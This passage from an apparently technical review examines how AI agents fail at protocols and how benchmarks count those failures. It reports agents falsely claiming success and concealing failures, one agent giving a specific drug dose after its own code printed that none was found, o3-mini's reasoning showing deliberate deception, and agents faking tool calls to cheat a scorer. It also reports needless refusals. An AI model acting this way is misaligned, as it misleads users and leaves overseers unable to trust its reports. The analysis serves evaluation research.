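An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct information in its conversation. The log then contains a genuine tool output followed by a statement that contradicts it. Roig found such cases in Granite 4 Small, which sometimes retrieved the full description of a database, reported that a necessary table was missing, and answered "null" even though it had all the data it needed.

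More often, an agent wrongly concludes that it has succeeded. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined 310 logs from ITBench, where agents diagnose faults in cloud systems. They labeled the agents' failures in each log using MAST, a list of 14 ways agent systems fail. "Incorrect verification", which includes declaring success without checking the evidence, was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones.

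That figure does not show that poor checking caused the failures. It is a relative increase, and without the underlying rates it could be a rise from 10% to about 15% or from 50% to 76%. Sebin and colleagues also classify incorrect verification as fatal in one part of their article and as recoverable in another, because it also occurs in successful runs. Whether or not poor checking caused the failures, they are right to recommend that the harness let the agent finish only after a tool confirms the result, for example by showing that an alert has cleared.

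Some agents lose track of earlier parts of the log. Sebin and colleagues found this in 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, 7% of Kimi K2's and none of Gemini-3-Flash's. An agent that no longer has access to its early results may guess them from what usually happens in such tasks, but the study did not measure how often this led to a false report.

### Error, guess or knowing misstatement

The same false sentence can be an error, a guess or a knowing misstatement. In the user-count task, the agent that forgot to exclude "nobody" and reported 13 made an error, because it misread a real output. An agent that answered 12 after its command failed was guessing, even though 12 is correct. If it also claimed to have counted the accounts, and knew that it had not, it made a knowing misstatement. The table lists the evidence an evaluator needs for each label.

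| Label | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|
| Error | A tool output that the agent could have mistaken for support |
| Guess | No output that supports the value, and no sign that the agent believed it had one |
| Knowing misstatement | A message or reasoning in which the agent recognizes that the statement is false, with no later output that could have changed its mind |

The last label is the hardest to justify. Guo and colleagues describe logs in which an agent's own code printed "Dose found: None" and the agent then gave a specific drug dose. This shows that the agent had been told the value was missing. It is weaker evidence that the model meant to mislead anyone, because the model might only have presented a guess too confidently.

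Reasoning text can provide better evidence of why a model made a false claim. Halstead and Westover point out that when a model without visible reasoning falsely claims to have done a task, it can be unclear whether it was confused or deceptive. They asked o3-mini for the result of a program and insisted that it carry out every step exactly as written. They report that on difficult requests like this, the model's reasoning frequently revealed deliberate deception. Reasoning that shows no deception does not establish that the model was confused, since a model may leave what it knows out of its reasoning.

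Evaluators can also change the situation and see whether the agent's report changes. Under the standard prompt in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was never dishonest when the tool reported an error. Many of its false answers in the other cases were therefore probably mistakes, made because it did not recognize that the tool had failed. That explanation is less plausible if an agent still claims success after an explicit error.

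For many purposes the evaluator doesn't need to determine what the agent intended. Smyth and colleagues count a claim as false whenever the agent's own log contradicts it. This method works only if the agent can't alter the log. They cite a METR report on an incident in which OpenAI agents tried to cheat on a cybersecurity test and expected the scorer to read their logs. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

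### An option to report failure

The simplest remedy is to give the agent an accepted way to report that it has no result. When Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before the answer, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the tool's output, without naming a failure status, lowered the rate only to 4.5–6.5%. The status line also reduced dishonesty under the prompts of three agent frameworks, though less completely. Under CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on a held-out set of questions.

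This experiment could not show how often the option makes an agent give up needlessly, because the tool failed every time. A model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. Suppose that in ordinary use tools fail in 5% of episodes. At the measured rates, the status line would prevent about 66 dishonest responses in 10,000 episodes. If it also made the agent give up in 1% of the 9,500 episodes where the tool worked, 95 answers would be lost. The option might still be worthwhile, since an invented medical result can do more harm than a missing one, but the developer needs both rates to decide.

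Tang and colleagues found that when nothing the user asked for was possible, telling the open models what they could not do cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0%, and the models more often declined honestly. The same approach did not reduce failures when the models had a tool for setting reminders. In that setup, detailed instructions to use the tool or admit that the task was impossible lowered failures by 4.4 percentage points but raised needless refusals by 8.8 points. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones lowered failures by 12.5 points and raised needless refusals by 0.8 points. The rewritten replies were honest but still left the user without a reminder.

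A more specific instruction can avoid some of this problem. Roig told DeepSeek V3.1 to answer 0 if a company was missing from the database, and its success rate on those tasks rose from 52.9% to 87.5%. Roig also told the model to inspect the database first, so the gain does not come only from having an answer for missing data. Writing such an instruction requires the developer to know in advance what might be missing.

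Agents may not report failure even when they can. VIGIL's agents could report "fail", yet most of their false reports of success came when they had made no progress at all. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problem, concealment fell by 33 to 48 points, but the models still left 25% to 50% of failures unreported.

Sethi and colleagues propose that the harness turn unusable tool outputs into explicit errors before the model reads them. They expect this to reduce invented answers without any change to the model, but have not tested it. To measure the downside as well, an evaluator would have to mix broken tools with working ones and count both invented answers and needless failures.

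## Failures in protocols between agents

In the protocols described so far, a program reads the agent's messages. When agents work together, another language model reads them. It can usually understand a message that a strict parser would reject, so fewer messages fail because of their form. However, it may misunderstand a message, and neither agent gets an error when that happens.

A harness that receives no tool call can send a reminder, but an agent that receives no reply can't tell whether its partner is still working, has stopped, or is also waiting. If the protocol doesn't specify which agent sends the message that ends the exchange, each may leave it to the other.

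### Two agents that both know the answer

In an invented two-agent version of the user-count task, agent A can run commands and agent B must send the "ANSWER:" line. Both know how to tell which accounts belong to people and know to exclude "nobody", so either could solve the task alone if it had full access.

Agent A excludes the account "nobody" in its command, gets 12, and writes "The count is 12." Agent B assumes that this figure still includes "nobody", subtracts one, and submits "ANSWER: 11". Every message is readable, but the pair has excluded the same account twice. A protocol that required A to list the accounts it had excluded would probably have prevented the error.

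In a second run, either agent may submit. Agent A writes "12, with nobody left out. Can you confirm and finish?" Agent B replies "Confirmed, 12. Nothing left to do on my side." Agent A waits for B to submit, while B treats its work as finished. The correct number is in the log, but time runs out before either agent sends a terminal message. An evaluator who saw only the two scores of zero might conclude that neither agent knew enough about Linux.

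*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) found similar failures in recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and worked for a different person or organization. The agents could communicate only through tools for listing other agents, sending messages and waiting for replies. Only the lead agent could end the task, and it had to decide when. Lead agents routinely submitted before their partners had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. In other teams, the agents kept asking each other questions and never submitted anything.

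False reports also spread easily in these teams. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent wrongly said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. Such runs can end without any visible fault, and *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, also found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal.

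### The collaboration gap

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 32 models solved mazes alone and in pairs. Each maze was a six-by-six grid of text symbols. A model working alone received either the full map or two partial maps that together showed every cell. In the paired test, two copies of the model each received one partial map. They had to agree on every move, move one cell at a time, and write "ACTI!" when they reached the goal. The researchers prescribed no other format and allowed up to 50 turns.

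Another language model extracted the route from the conversation. A program then tried many possible coordinate systems and used the most favorable reading. The main score was

(*a* − *b*) / *a*

where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance still left from the last valid position. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, and a pair that ends up farther away than it started scores below 0.

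With the full map, half the models solved almost every maze alone. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two partial maps, and nearly all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves, though the size of the drop varied widely. Pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.99, almost the same as GPT-5 alone. Pairs of o3 scored 0.88 and reached the goal in 66% of runs. GPT-4.1 mini could also solve mazes alone, but its pairs scored 0.39 and reached the goal in 1% of runs.

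Davidson and colleagues also paired different models and found that the result often depended on which model wrote first. In the table, the stronger model is the one that scored higher when paired with itself.

| Stronger and weaker model | Score, stronger starts | Score, weaker starts | Goal reached, stronger starts | Goal reached, weaker starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 52% | 31% |
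| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 0.73 | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite | 0.54 | 0.58 | 34% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 36% | 54% |

Starting with the stronger model usually helped, but not always. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to write short messages, which caused problems with weaker partners. In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message before a weaker model took over, and the pair still did much better than two weak models. By then o3 had seen only its own partial map, so it could not have revealed the whole route. Its message defined a coordinate system and asked for the missing cells. The longer the weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped.

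### What else could explain the gap

Strict formatting cannot explain most of the gap, because "ACTI!" was the only fixed phrase, but some protocol failures did occur. Cohere's Command A sometimes wrote "ACTI!" after wrongly concluding that it had reached the goal. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the previous move, or split up to explore separately, which the scoring software could not handle. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 when paired with a copy of itself, but 0.86 when paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini started the conversation. Two copies of Gemini scored 0.76, so Claude's low score with itself is weak evidence that it was bad at solving mazes.

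The paired test added a partner, but it also changed the task. A model working alone proposed a whole route and could review it once, while a pair had to move one cell at a time and keep track of its position over many messages. The study did not test a single model moving one cell per turn, so its results don't show how much of the difficulty came from working step by step and how much came from collaborating.

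Another explanation is poor grounding, meaning that the agents did not establish a shared understanding of what their messages referred to. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), so neither position revealed the mistake. Across 53 pairings, a score for how well agents shared and merged their maps correlated with the outcome at 0.69. The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for model strength, but it doesn't prove that grounding caused success. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found similar problems in other tasks, including 109 descriptions of agents that moved without confirming the layout.

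The maze agents had to invent part of the protocol themselves. No instruction told them to agree on coordinates, so failing to do so was not disobedience. When o3 opened the conversation, it supplied the missing rules, and the weaker model mainly had to follow them. The gain from letting o3 start suggests that some weak models could follow a good protocol better than they could devise one.

Models can also fail at mazes without making formatting errors. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), four models attempted mazes alone, and all 1,230 recorded steps could be parsed. Success rates ranged from 22% for Command R, an old model, to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The mazes and rules differed from those used with pairs, so these results do not show whether the gap in pairs has closed.

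### A protocol that leaves out necessary information

A pair can also fail because its messages carry too little information. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this with a task in which Alice and Bob must choose action 0 or action 1. Alice knows *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob knows *b*₂. Each value is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In one version, the probability that action 1 is right is

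0.5 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

Suppose the three values are +1, −1 and +1. The probability is then 0.45, so action 0 is the better choice. Alice doesn't know *b*₂, so she estimates 0.70 and proposes action 1. Bob can work out from her proposal that *b*₁ is +1. He estimates 0.55 and also proposes action 1. He would have made the same proposal if *b*₂ had been +1, so Alice learns nothing from it and wrongly proposes action 1 again.

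If the agents send probabilities instead, Alice sends 0.70 and Bob replies with 0.55. She infers from his lower figure that *b*₂ is −1, revises her estimate to 0.45, and chooses action 0. When messages name only an action, the pair chooses wrongly in a quarter of cases, even though both agents reason perfectly and obey the protocol.

Shi and colleagues then had language models solve the collaborative maze task. Asking models to state probabilities was often no better than asking for a proposed move, because the stated probabilities did not reliably match how often the models were right. Correcting the probabilities for this error consistently improved performance. Many of the smaller models that Davidson and colleagues tested never shared their maps and discussed only the next few moves, which could cause a similar loss of information even though their protocol let them write anything.

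### Format errors and reasoning errors

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured format errors and reasoning errors separately. Two agents had to sort objects into bins using clues such as "these two objects belong in the same row". Each agent had only some of the clues and could reach only part of the table. The researchers varied whether agents could volunteer clues, ask for them, do both, or do neither. Scripts compared every step with the game's log and labeled the errors, so no human or language model had to judge them.

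The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that the researchers had trained on the game. A step could have more than one error.

| Permitted communication | Games solved | Steps with a format error | Steps with a wrong inference from the clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer and ask | 58.7% | 0.19% | 28.2% |
| Volunteer only | 37.0% | 0.59% | 19.1% |
| Ask only | 56.7% | 0.00% | 27.4% |
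| None | 84.7% | 0.00% | 27.4% |

The agents rarely made format errors, but they had learned the format by training on about 10,000 sample steps, so an untrained model might make more. Many of their other errors were in well-formed messages that a parser would accept. For example, when agents could both volunteer information and ask for it, they named the wrong starting bin for an object in 8.3% of steps, and 59.9% of the clues they shared were redundant.

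The silent agents solved the most games because they tried placements until the game accepted one, so their high score is poor evidence that they could collaborate. They also ran on a version of the model without written reasoning, which means the table does not isolate the effect of communication.

Peng and colleagues also added a program that checked up to four proposed actions at each step against the game's rules and the clues the agent knew, then chose the first valid one. Agents that could both volunteer and request information solved 89.3% of games with this program and 58.7% without it. *Maat* (2026) proposes rule-based checks for when one agent hands work to another, such as checking whether a message contains every required field.

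Even with the checker, a mismatch between agents could make a game much harder. Pairs that could only volunteer clues solved 65.3% of games, and pairs that could only ask for them solved 82.7%. Pairs with one agent of each type solved only 41.0%. The agent that could ask was able to share its own clues only when asked, and its partner had no way to ask. Its clues therefore could not reach its partner, although the two agents together had enough clues to solve every game.

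### What agents must send, select and use

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, compared agents with the best result that their messages allowed. They divide successful communication into sufficiency (the message format can carry the necessary information), selection (the sender chooses the right facts) and utilization (the receiver uses them correctly). They measure insufficiency by the loss

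Δ = *R*(messages) − *R*(all evidence)

where *R* is the lowest average prediction error that a perfect reasoner could achieve with that information.

In one example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Combining these reports still gives only a 50% chance of a match, but the agents could settle the question by naming the connectors. In a longer version with several product specifications, combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. In a separate series of tests, the measured loss for Qwen3.5-27B closely matched the theoretical value of Δ.

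When one agent has a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and the other has a question about one of them, they can exchange fewer bits if the second agent sends its question first. Six bits can then identify the entry and one bit can answer, whereas the table's owner must send about 64 bits if it hasn't received the question. With a limit of 64 tokens, the two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when one agent asked first, compared with 74 when the table's owner sent entries without receiving the question. The advantage disappeared when a more compact code let the whole table fit within the limit.

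Gemma 4, a small Google model, left out the question it was supposed to ask in 32 of 50 exchanges, but the pair still answered 35 correctly. If the agents guessed in those 32 exchanges, with a 50% chance of being right, and succeeded in the other 18, they would get 34 correct on average. A score of 70% can therefore hide a failure to communicate in almost two-thirds of exchanges.

To test utilization, Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries. The model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens, and in all 25 with a limit of 32,768. The message contained everything the model needed under both limits, so the three errors came from how it read the table under the lower one.

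### Classifying failures to stop and to check

Most multi-agent tasks have no exact benchmark, so researchers classify failures by reading logs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the list of failure types that the ITBench analysis used. Four of the types concern when agents stop and whether they check their work.

| Failure type | Share of all labeled failures |
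|---|---|
| Unaware of when to stop | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

Together they account for 35.9% of the labeled failures. One run can have several labels, so this figure is different from the share of runs that failed in these ways. An agent that fails to recognize when to stop may cause a no-report failure, and premature termination can cut off a partner that still has something to add. In ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company, one agent ended a conversation without the other's consent. *Maat* omits the frequencies of individual types because they changed between revisions of MAST.

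Cemri and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Human annotators reached 0.88, and a language model used as an annotator reached 0.77. Agreement was 0.79 on systems not used to develop the list. Identifying a single main cause may be harder. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators using four categories derived from MAST reached only 0.62 on the primary category, on a version of kappa for several annotators.

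A list of errors in failed runs also does not show which errors caused the failures. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed multi-round debates among agents. They found that agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates and made faulty group decisions in 83.4%. The first figure is high partly because the sample includes only failed debates, and agents that end with a wrong answer have usually not recovered from their errors.

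For a fairer comparison, Pitre and colleagues had a model label debates without seeing whether the final answer was right. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35% of each, but agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and only 20% of successful ones. Access to a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

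## How evaluations count protocol failures

Reading logs closely is slow, so most evaluations rely on a label that the harness records when an episode ends. The label shows what stopped the episode, but often not why the agent failed, or even whether it failed.

### Labels for how an episode ends

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments and gave every episode one of five finish reasons:

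- *Complete*: the episode ended normally.
- *Invalid format*: the agent did not follow the format instructions.
- *Invalid action*: the message had the right format but requested an action that the environment did not allow.
- *Task limit exceeded*: the agent used up its turns without solving the problem, or repeated itself for many turns.
- *Context limit exceeded*: the conversation grew longer than the model could read.

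The table shows how often each one occurred, in percent of episodes.

| Environment | Complete | Invalid format | Invalid action | Task limit | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
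| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

The models are long out of date, but the table still shows how much these shares depend on the environment. The same models produced an invalid format in 53.3% of database episodes and in almost no operating-system episodes. Liu and colleagues explain that the database environment checked the format strictly and allowed no second attempt. Its format also resembled one that some models had probably seen in training, and they may have used the familiar one instead.

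How an episode ended did not reliably show how well the agent did. In the operating-system environment, 75% of episodes ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so at most about one in seven normal endings was correct. In the lateral thinking puzzles, an agent could reach the turn limit and still earn credit. The agent asks yes-or-no questions to work out a hidden story, and its score is the share of the story it has recovered when its turns run out.

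Liu and colleagues attribute invalid formats and actions mostly to poor instruction following, and exceeded task limits to weak reasoning and decision-making. The labels alone are not enough to establish these causes. An agent that picks an impossible action in a household task may have ignored the list of permitted actions, or it may have misjudged where an object was. An agent that solves the problem but never submits the answer would exceed the task limit and be counted as a weak reasoner.

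*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) names that last failure separately. It describes four ways agents fail and the status the harness records for each.

| Failure | Recorded status |
|---|---|
| The agent submits a wrong answer in the correct format | `completed` |
| The agent carries out several operations but never submits an answer | `task_limit_reached` |
| The agent breaks the required format | `agent_validation_failed` |
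| The conversation outgrows the model's context window | `agent_context_limit` |

The benchmark's term for the missing submission is "failure to commit". However, `task_limit_reached` would also apply to an agent that made no progress, so a person has to read the log to tell the two cases apart.

A missing submission hides more of an agent's work in some tasks than in others. In the benchmark's database environment, an agent that answers a question must submit the result. For a task that changes the database, the harness instead compares a hash of the final database with the hash of the correct one. An evaluator can therefore find a correct change in the database even if the agent never reports it, but can find an unsubmitted answer only in the log.

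### What agents had achieved when they reached a limit

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) graded every episode the same way, whether or not the agent had submitted its work. Its tasks require an agent to write or repair the configuration files that turn application code into a running service. Most tasks allowed 40 tool calls, and the prompt stated the limit. When an episode ended, the harness collected the agent's files, destroyed its working environment, rebuilt the service in a fresh one and ran hidden checks. The agent got no credit for a service it had started by hand unless its files could reproduce that service.

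Seven models each attempted 136 tasks once, which gave 952 episodes. In 226 of these, the agent was stopped by a limit, which in all but one case was the limit on tool calls. The rebuilt service still passed every check in 123 of the 226, or 54%. Agents submitted their work in 719 episodes, and 516 of those passed, or 72%. Agents that submitted were therefore more likely to have succeeded, but reaching a limit did not reliably indicate failure.

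Many evaluations would have scored those 123 episodes as zero. The last column of the table shows each model's score if only submitted work counted.

| Model | Tasks solved | Solved, but ended by a limit | Score | Score for submitted work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 102 | 27 | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 99 | 15 | 72.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95 | 2 | 69.9% | 68.4% |
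| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95 | 31 | 69.9% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90 | 26 | 66.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 86 | 0 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 72 | 22 | 52.9% | 36.8% |

If scoring ignored unsubmitted work, Gemini-3.6-Flash would drop from first place to fourth, and GPT-5.6-Luna would rise from sixth to second. The two GPT models typically finished in about 10 tool calls, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro typically used 35, so this rule would mainly reward models that stop early. The rescoring may exaggerate the effect, because agents might have submitted sooner under a stricter rule.

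The 103 unsuccessful episodes that ended at a limit had also reached different points. In 22 of them, the files did not build. In 43, the service built but did not start reliably. In 33, it ran but behaved incorrectly, and in 5 it worked but broke another requirement, such as a maximum size. The same "limit reached" label covers all of these cases and the 123 successes.

The *FDE-Bench* harness also ends an episode if the agent stops calling tools and does not resume after a reminder. None of the 952 episodes is recorded as ending this way, though one has no recorded status. Agents in this benchmark therefore seem to have rarely, if ever, given up by writing prose, a behavior UK AISI found in older models' cybersecurity logs.

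*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a corrected version of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The benchmark grades whatever state the agent leaves behind when its time runs out, and 11.8% of these timed-out attempts passed. This share is lower than in *FDE-Bench*, possibly because Terminal-Bench limits clock time instead of tool calls, but the tasks and models also differ.

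Most of the timed-out agents had not finished, but many could have done so with more time. Timeouts made up more than half of all failed attempts, with the share ranging from 18% in one harness to 68% in another. Buchanan and colleagues then gave some agents up to 32 times the original time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 percentage points higher in the Codex harness than in the Terminus-2 harness, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Some tasks remained unsolved even when almost no attempts timed out, which helped identify what the agents could not do in that setup.

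Evaluations can also mislabel valid work as completed but wrong. When researchers repaired faulty instructions and tests, the pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%. Before the repairs, the tests had often rejected valid solutions.

### A rule for missed and premature endings

An evaluator must compare when an agent finished the work with when it ended the episode to tell whether it stopped at the right time. *Diagnosing with Insights* describes AgentScope, a system that expresses each type of failure as a condition to test against the log. If code cannot test the condition, a language model answers a yes-or-no question. For example, a log contains an "action mismatch" if an action does not fit the purpose stated in the previous step.

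A rule for endings can take the same form. Let done(*t*) be 1 if the agent's work, as it stands after step *t*, would pass the task's checks, and 0 otherwise. Let *T* be the episode's last step and *k* the number of extra steps the evaluator allows for checking.

- Missed ending: done(*t*) = 1 for some step *t* with *t* + *k* < *T*.
- Premature ending: the agent sends its terminal message at step *T*, done(*T*) = 0, and some of the budget is left.

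In the user-count task, one agent gets the right number from its first command but keeps running commands until it reaches the limit. With *k* set to 3, the rule flags this as a missed ending. The rule would also flag the Excel agent that created the required sheet and then kept adding more, because it applies to every step and not only to the final state, which the extra sheets spoiled.

The choice of *k*, the number of extra steps allowed, can change whether an evaluator flags a run. Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average after its first passing test on SWE-bench, so an evaluator would flag an average run at *k* = 5 but not at *k* = 20. The rule for premature endings has a different weakness, because it flags an agent that reports 13 accounts with time to spare even if the agent would have kept repeating the same mistake.

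The evaluator also needs a way to calculate done(*t*). Replaying the episode and running the tests after every step gives a direct answer, but it is slow and works only for tasks with automatic tests. A language model can judge a wider range of tasks, but less reliably. AgentScope named the right type of failure in 42% to 46% of 303 logs into which failures of ten types had been inserted, compared with 18% to 21% for a language model that read the whole log at once. AgentScope's score is generous because it could name several types and needed only one to be right.

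### Multiplying the played rate by quality

Some benchmarks include protocol failures in the score instead of labeling them. In *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), models play text games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain related words and another guesses it. A program called the Game Master passes messages between the players and checks every move. If a move is invalid, the program prompts the player again, and it aborts the game if the player still has not produced a valid move after a set number of requests. The checking is deliberately strict, and even a slight variation in format makes a move invalid.

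Clembench measures two things in each game. The played rate is the share of episodes that reach the end without being aborted. The conditional quality is the average score over those episodes only. In Taboo, a pair scores 100 if the first guess is right, 50 if the second is, 33 if the third is, and 0 if all three are wrong. Clembench then averages each measure over the games and combines them, in a formula that Huq and Madhyastha write as

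clemscore = (average % played × average quality) / 100

Reporting played rate and quality separately can reveal differences that a single score would hide. In the basic version of Wordle, where a player guesses a five-letter word using feedback about individual letters, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5 completed every game but never found the word, so their played rate was 100% and their quality was zero.

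Protocol and skill are harder to separate in Taboo. The rules ban certain words, but describing something without the obvious words is also the main skill the game tests. A low played rate in Taboo may therefore reflect a lack of skill as well as poor attention to format.

GPT-4 had the highest clemscore of the nine models in the 2023 study, at 59.48. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) later reported in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* that people completed every episode. Their average quality score was 86.93, from scores of 72 in Wordle, 80.5 in Taboo, 95.2 in a drawing game and 100 in a game of identifying pictures from descriptions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which led the benchmark's leaderboard at the time, averaged 82.23 on the same games. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this gap is weak evidence of how the best models now compare with people.

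Two models can have the same clemscore and very different results because clembench averages over games before it multiplies. Suppose there are two games, and an aborted episode counts as zero.

| | Game 1: played, quality | Game 2: played, quality | Average with aborted episodes as zero | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100%, 20 | 20%, 100 | 20 | 36 |
| Model Y | 100%, 100 | 20%, 20 | 52 | 36 |

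Both models have an average played rate of 60% and an average quality of 60, so both get a clemscore of 36, even though model Y earns more than twice as many points per episode.

Quality figures can also rest on very few episodes. In a version of Wordle with a clue and a second player who comments on each guess, Falcon-40B had a quality of 100, about twice GPT-4's 49. Falcon had completed only one of 30 episodes and won it, while GPT-4 had completed all 30. The published scores also show that a model's average quality excludes any game in which it completed no episodes. Falcon's clemscore was only 0.71 because its average played rate was below 1%.

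### Why the completed episodes may not be typical

Falcon's result is an extreme case of selection bias. Conditional quality leaves out aborted episodes, which may differ from completed ones in ways that affect the score.

Long episodes are more likely to be aborted because they offer more chances to make an error. In a hypothetical benchmark, half the tasks take 5 turns and half take 50. With perfect formatting, the agent would score 80% on the short tasks and 20% on the long ones, for an average of 50%. If each turn has a 3% chance of a format error that ends the episode, about 86% of the short episodes finish, but only 22% of the long ones do. The played rate (the share of episodes that finish) is then 54%, and the conditional quality (the average score on those episodes) is 68%. Fixing every format error would lower conditional quality from 68% to 50%, so the agent would seem to have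 become worse at the task even though its skill had not changed.

Skill can also affect which episodes are aborted. In Wordle, a player who finds the word on the second turn has no more turns in which to make an invalid move, while a weaker player has to keep guessing and could abort the game with any guess. Both effects make the remaining episodes look better than the full set would.

The bias can also go the other way. In clembench's drawing game, one player describes a grid of symbols and the other tries to reproduce it. GPT-4 completed only 77.5% of these games. In the logs that Chalamalasetti and colleagues examined, the model had written the instructions for several turns in a single message. A model that can plan the whole description in advance may be good at the game, so its aborted games would not necessarily have been its worst.

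### How large the uncertainty is

An evaluator can calculate how much the missing episodes could matter. Let *p* be the played rate and *q* the conditional quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *u* be the average score that the agent would have earned on the aborted episodes if it had followed the protocol. Its score under perfect compliance would then be

*S* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*u*

The evaluator knows *p* and *q* but not *u*. Since *u* must lie between 0 and 1,

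*pq* ≤ *S* ≤ *pq* + (1 − *p*)

The range is 1 − *p* wide, so it shrinks as agents complete a larger share of episodes. The calculation assumes only that better compliance would not have changed the scores of completed episodes.

Huq and Madhyastha measured both quantities for the small model Qwen3.5-2B on a set of dialogue games, before and after training it on successful games.

| | Played rate | Conditional quality | Lowest possible *S* | Highest possible *S* |
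|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 41.7% | 12% | 83% |
| After the first stage of training | 85.6% | 53.5% | 46% | 60% |

The clemscore nearly quadrupled, from 11.9 to 45.8, mostly because the played rate tripled. If quality had stayed at 41.7%, the higher played rate would have raised the clemscore to about 35.7.

The later range lies entirely inside the earlier one, so the model's skill could have risen, stayed the same or fallen. The ranges are only illustrative because the figures are averages over several games. Exact limits would require doing the calculation for each game separately or for all the episodes pooled together.

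The ranges narrow if we assume that the model would have done no better on the aborted games than on the games it completed, so that *u* is at most *q*. *S* then lies between *pq* and *q*, which gives 12% to 42% before training and 46% to 53% afterward. These ranges no longer overlap, so under this assumption the model's skill must have risen.

The claim that skill rose therefore depends on how the untrained model would have done in the games it never finished. It would have needed to average about 47% on those games to match the trained model's lowest possible score, compared with the 41.7% it achieved on the others. Longer games are probably harder, which makes that average less likely, but the difference is only 5 or 6 points, so we can't rule it out without looking at the games.

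Sometimes the ranges don't overlap, even without extra assumptions. In the 2023 drawing game, GPT-3.5 completed 97.5% of games with a quality score of 60.3, and GPT-4 completed 77.5% with a score of 89.1. GPT-3.5's range is 58.8 to 61.3, and GPT-4's is 69.0 to 91.5. GPT-4 is therefore ahead even if it would have scored zero in every game it aborted. However, each model played only 40 games, so the gap of about 8 points between the ranges could be due to chance.

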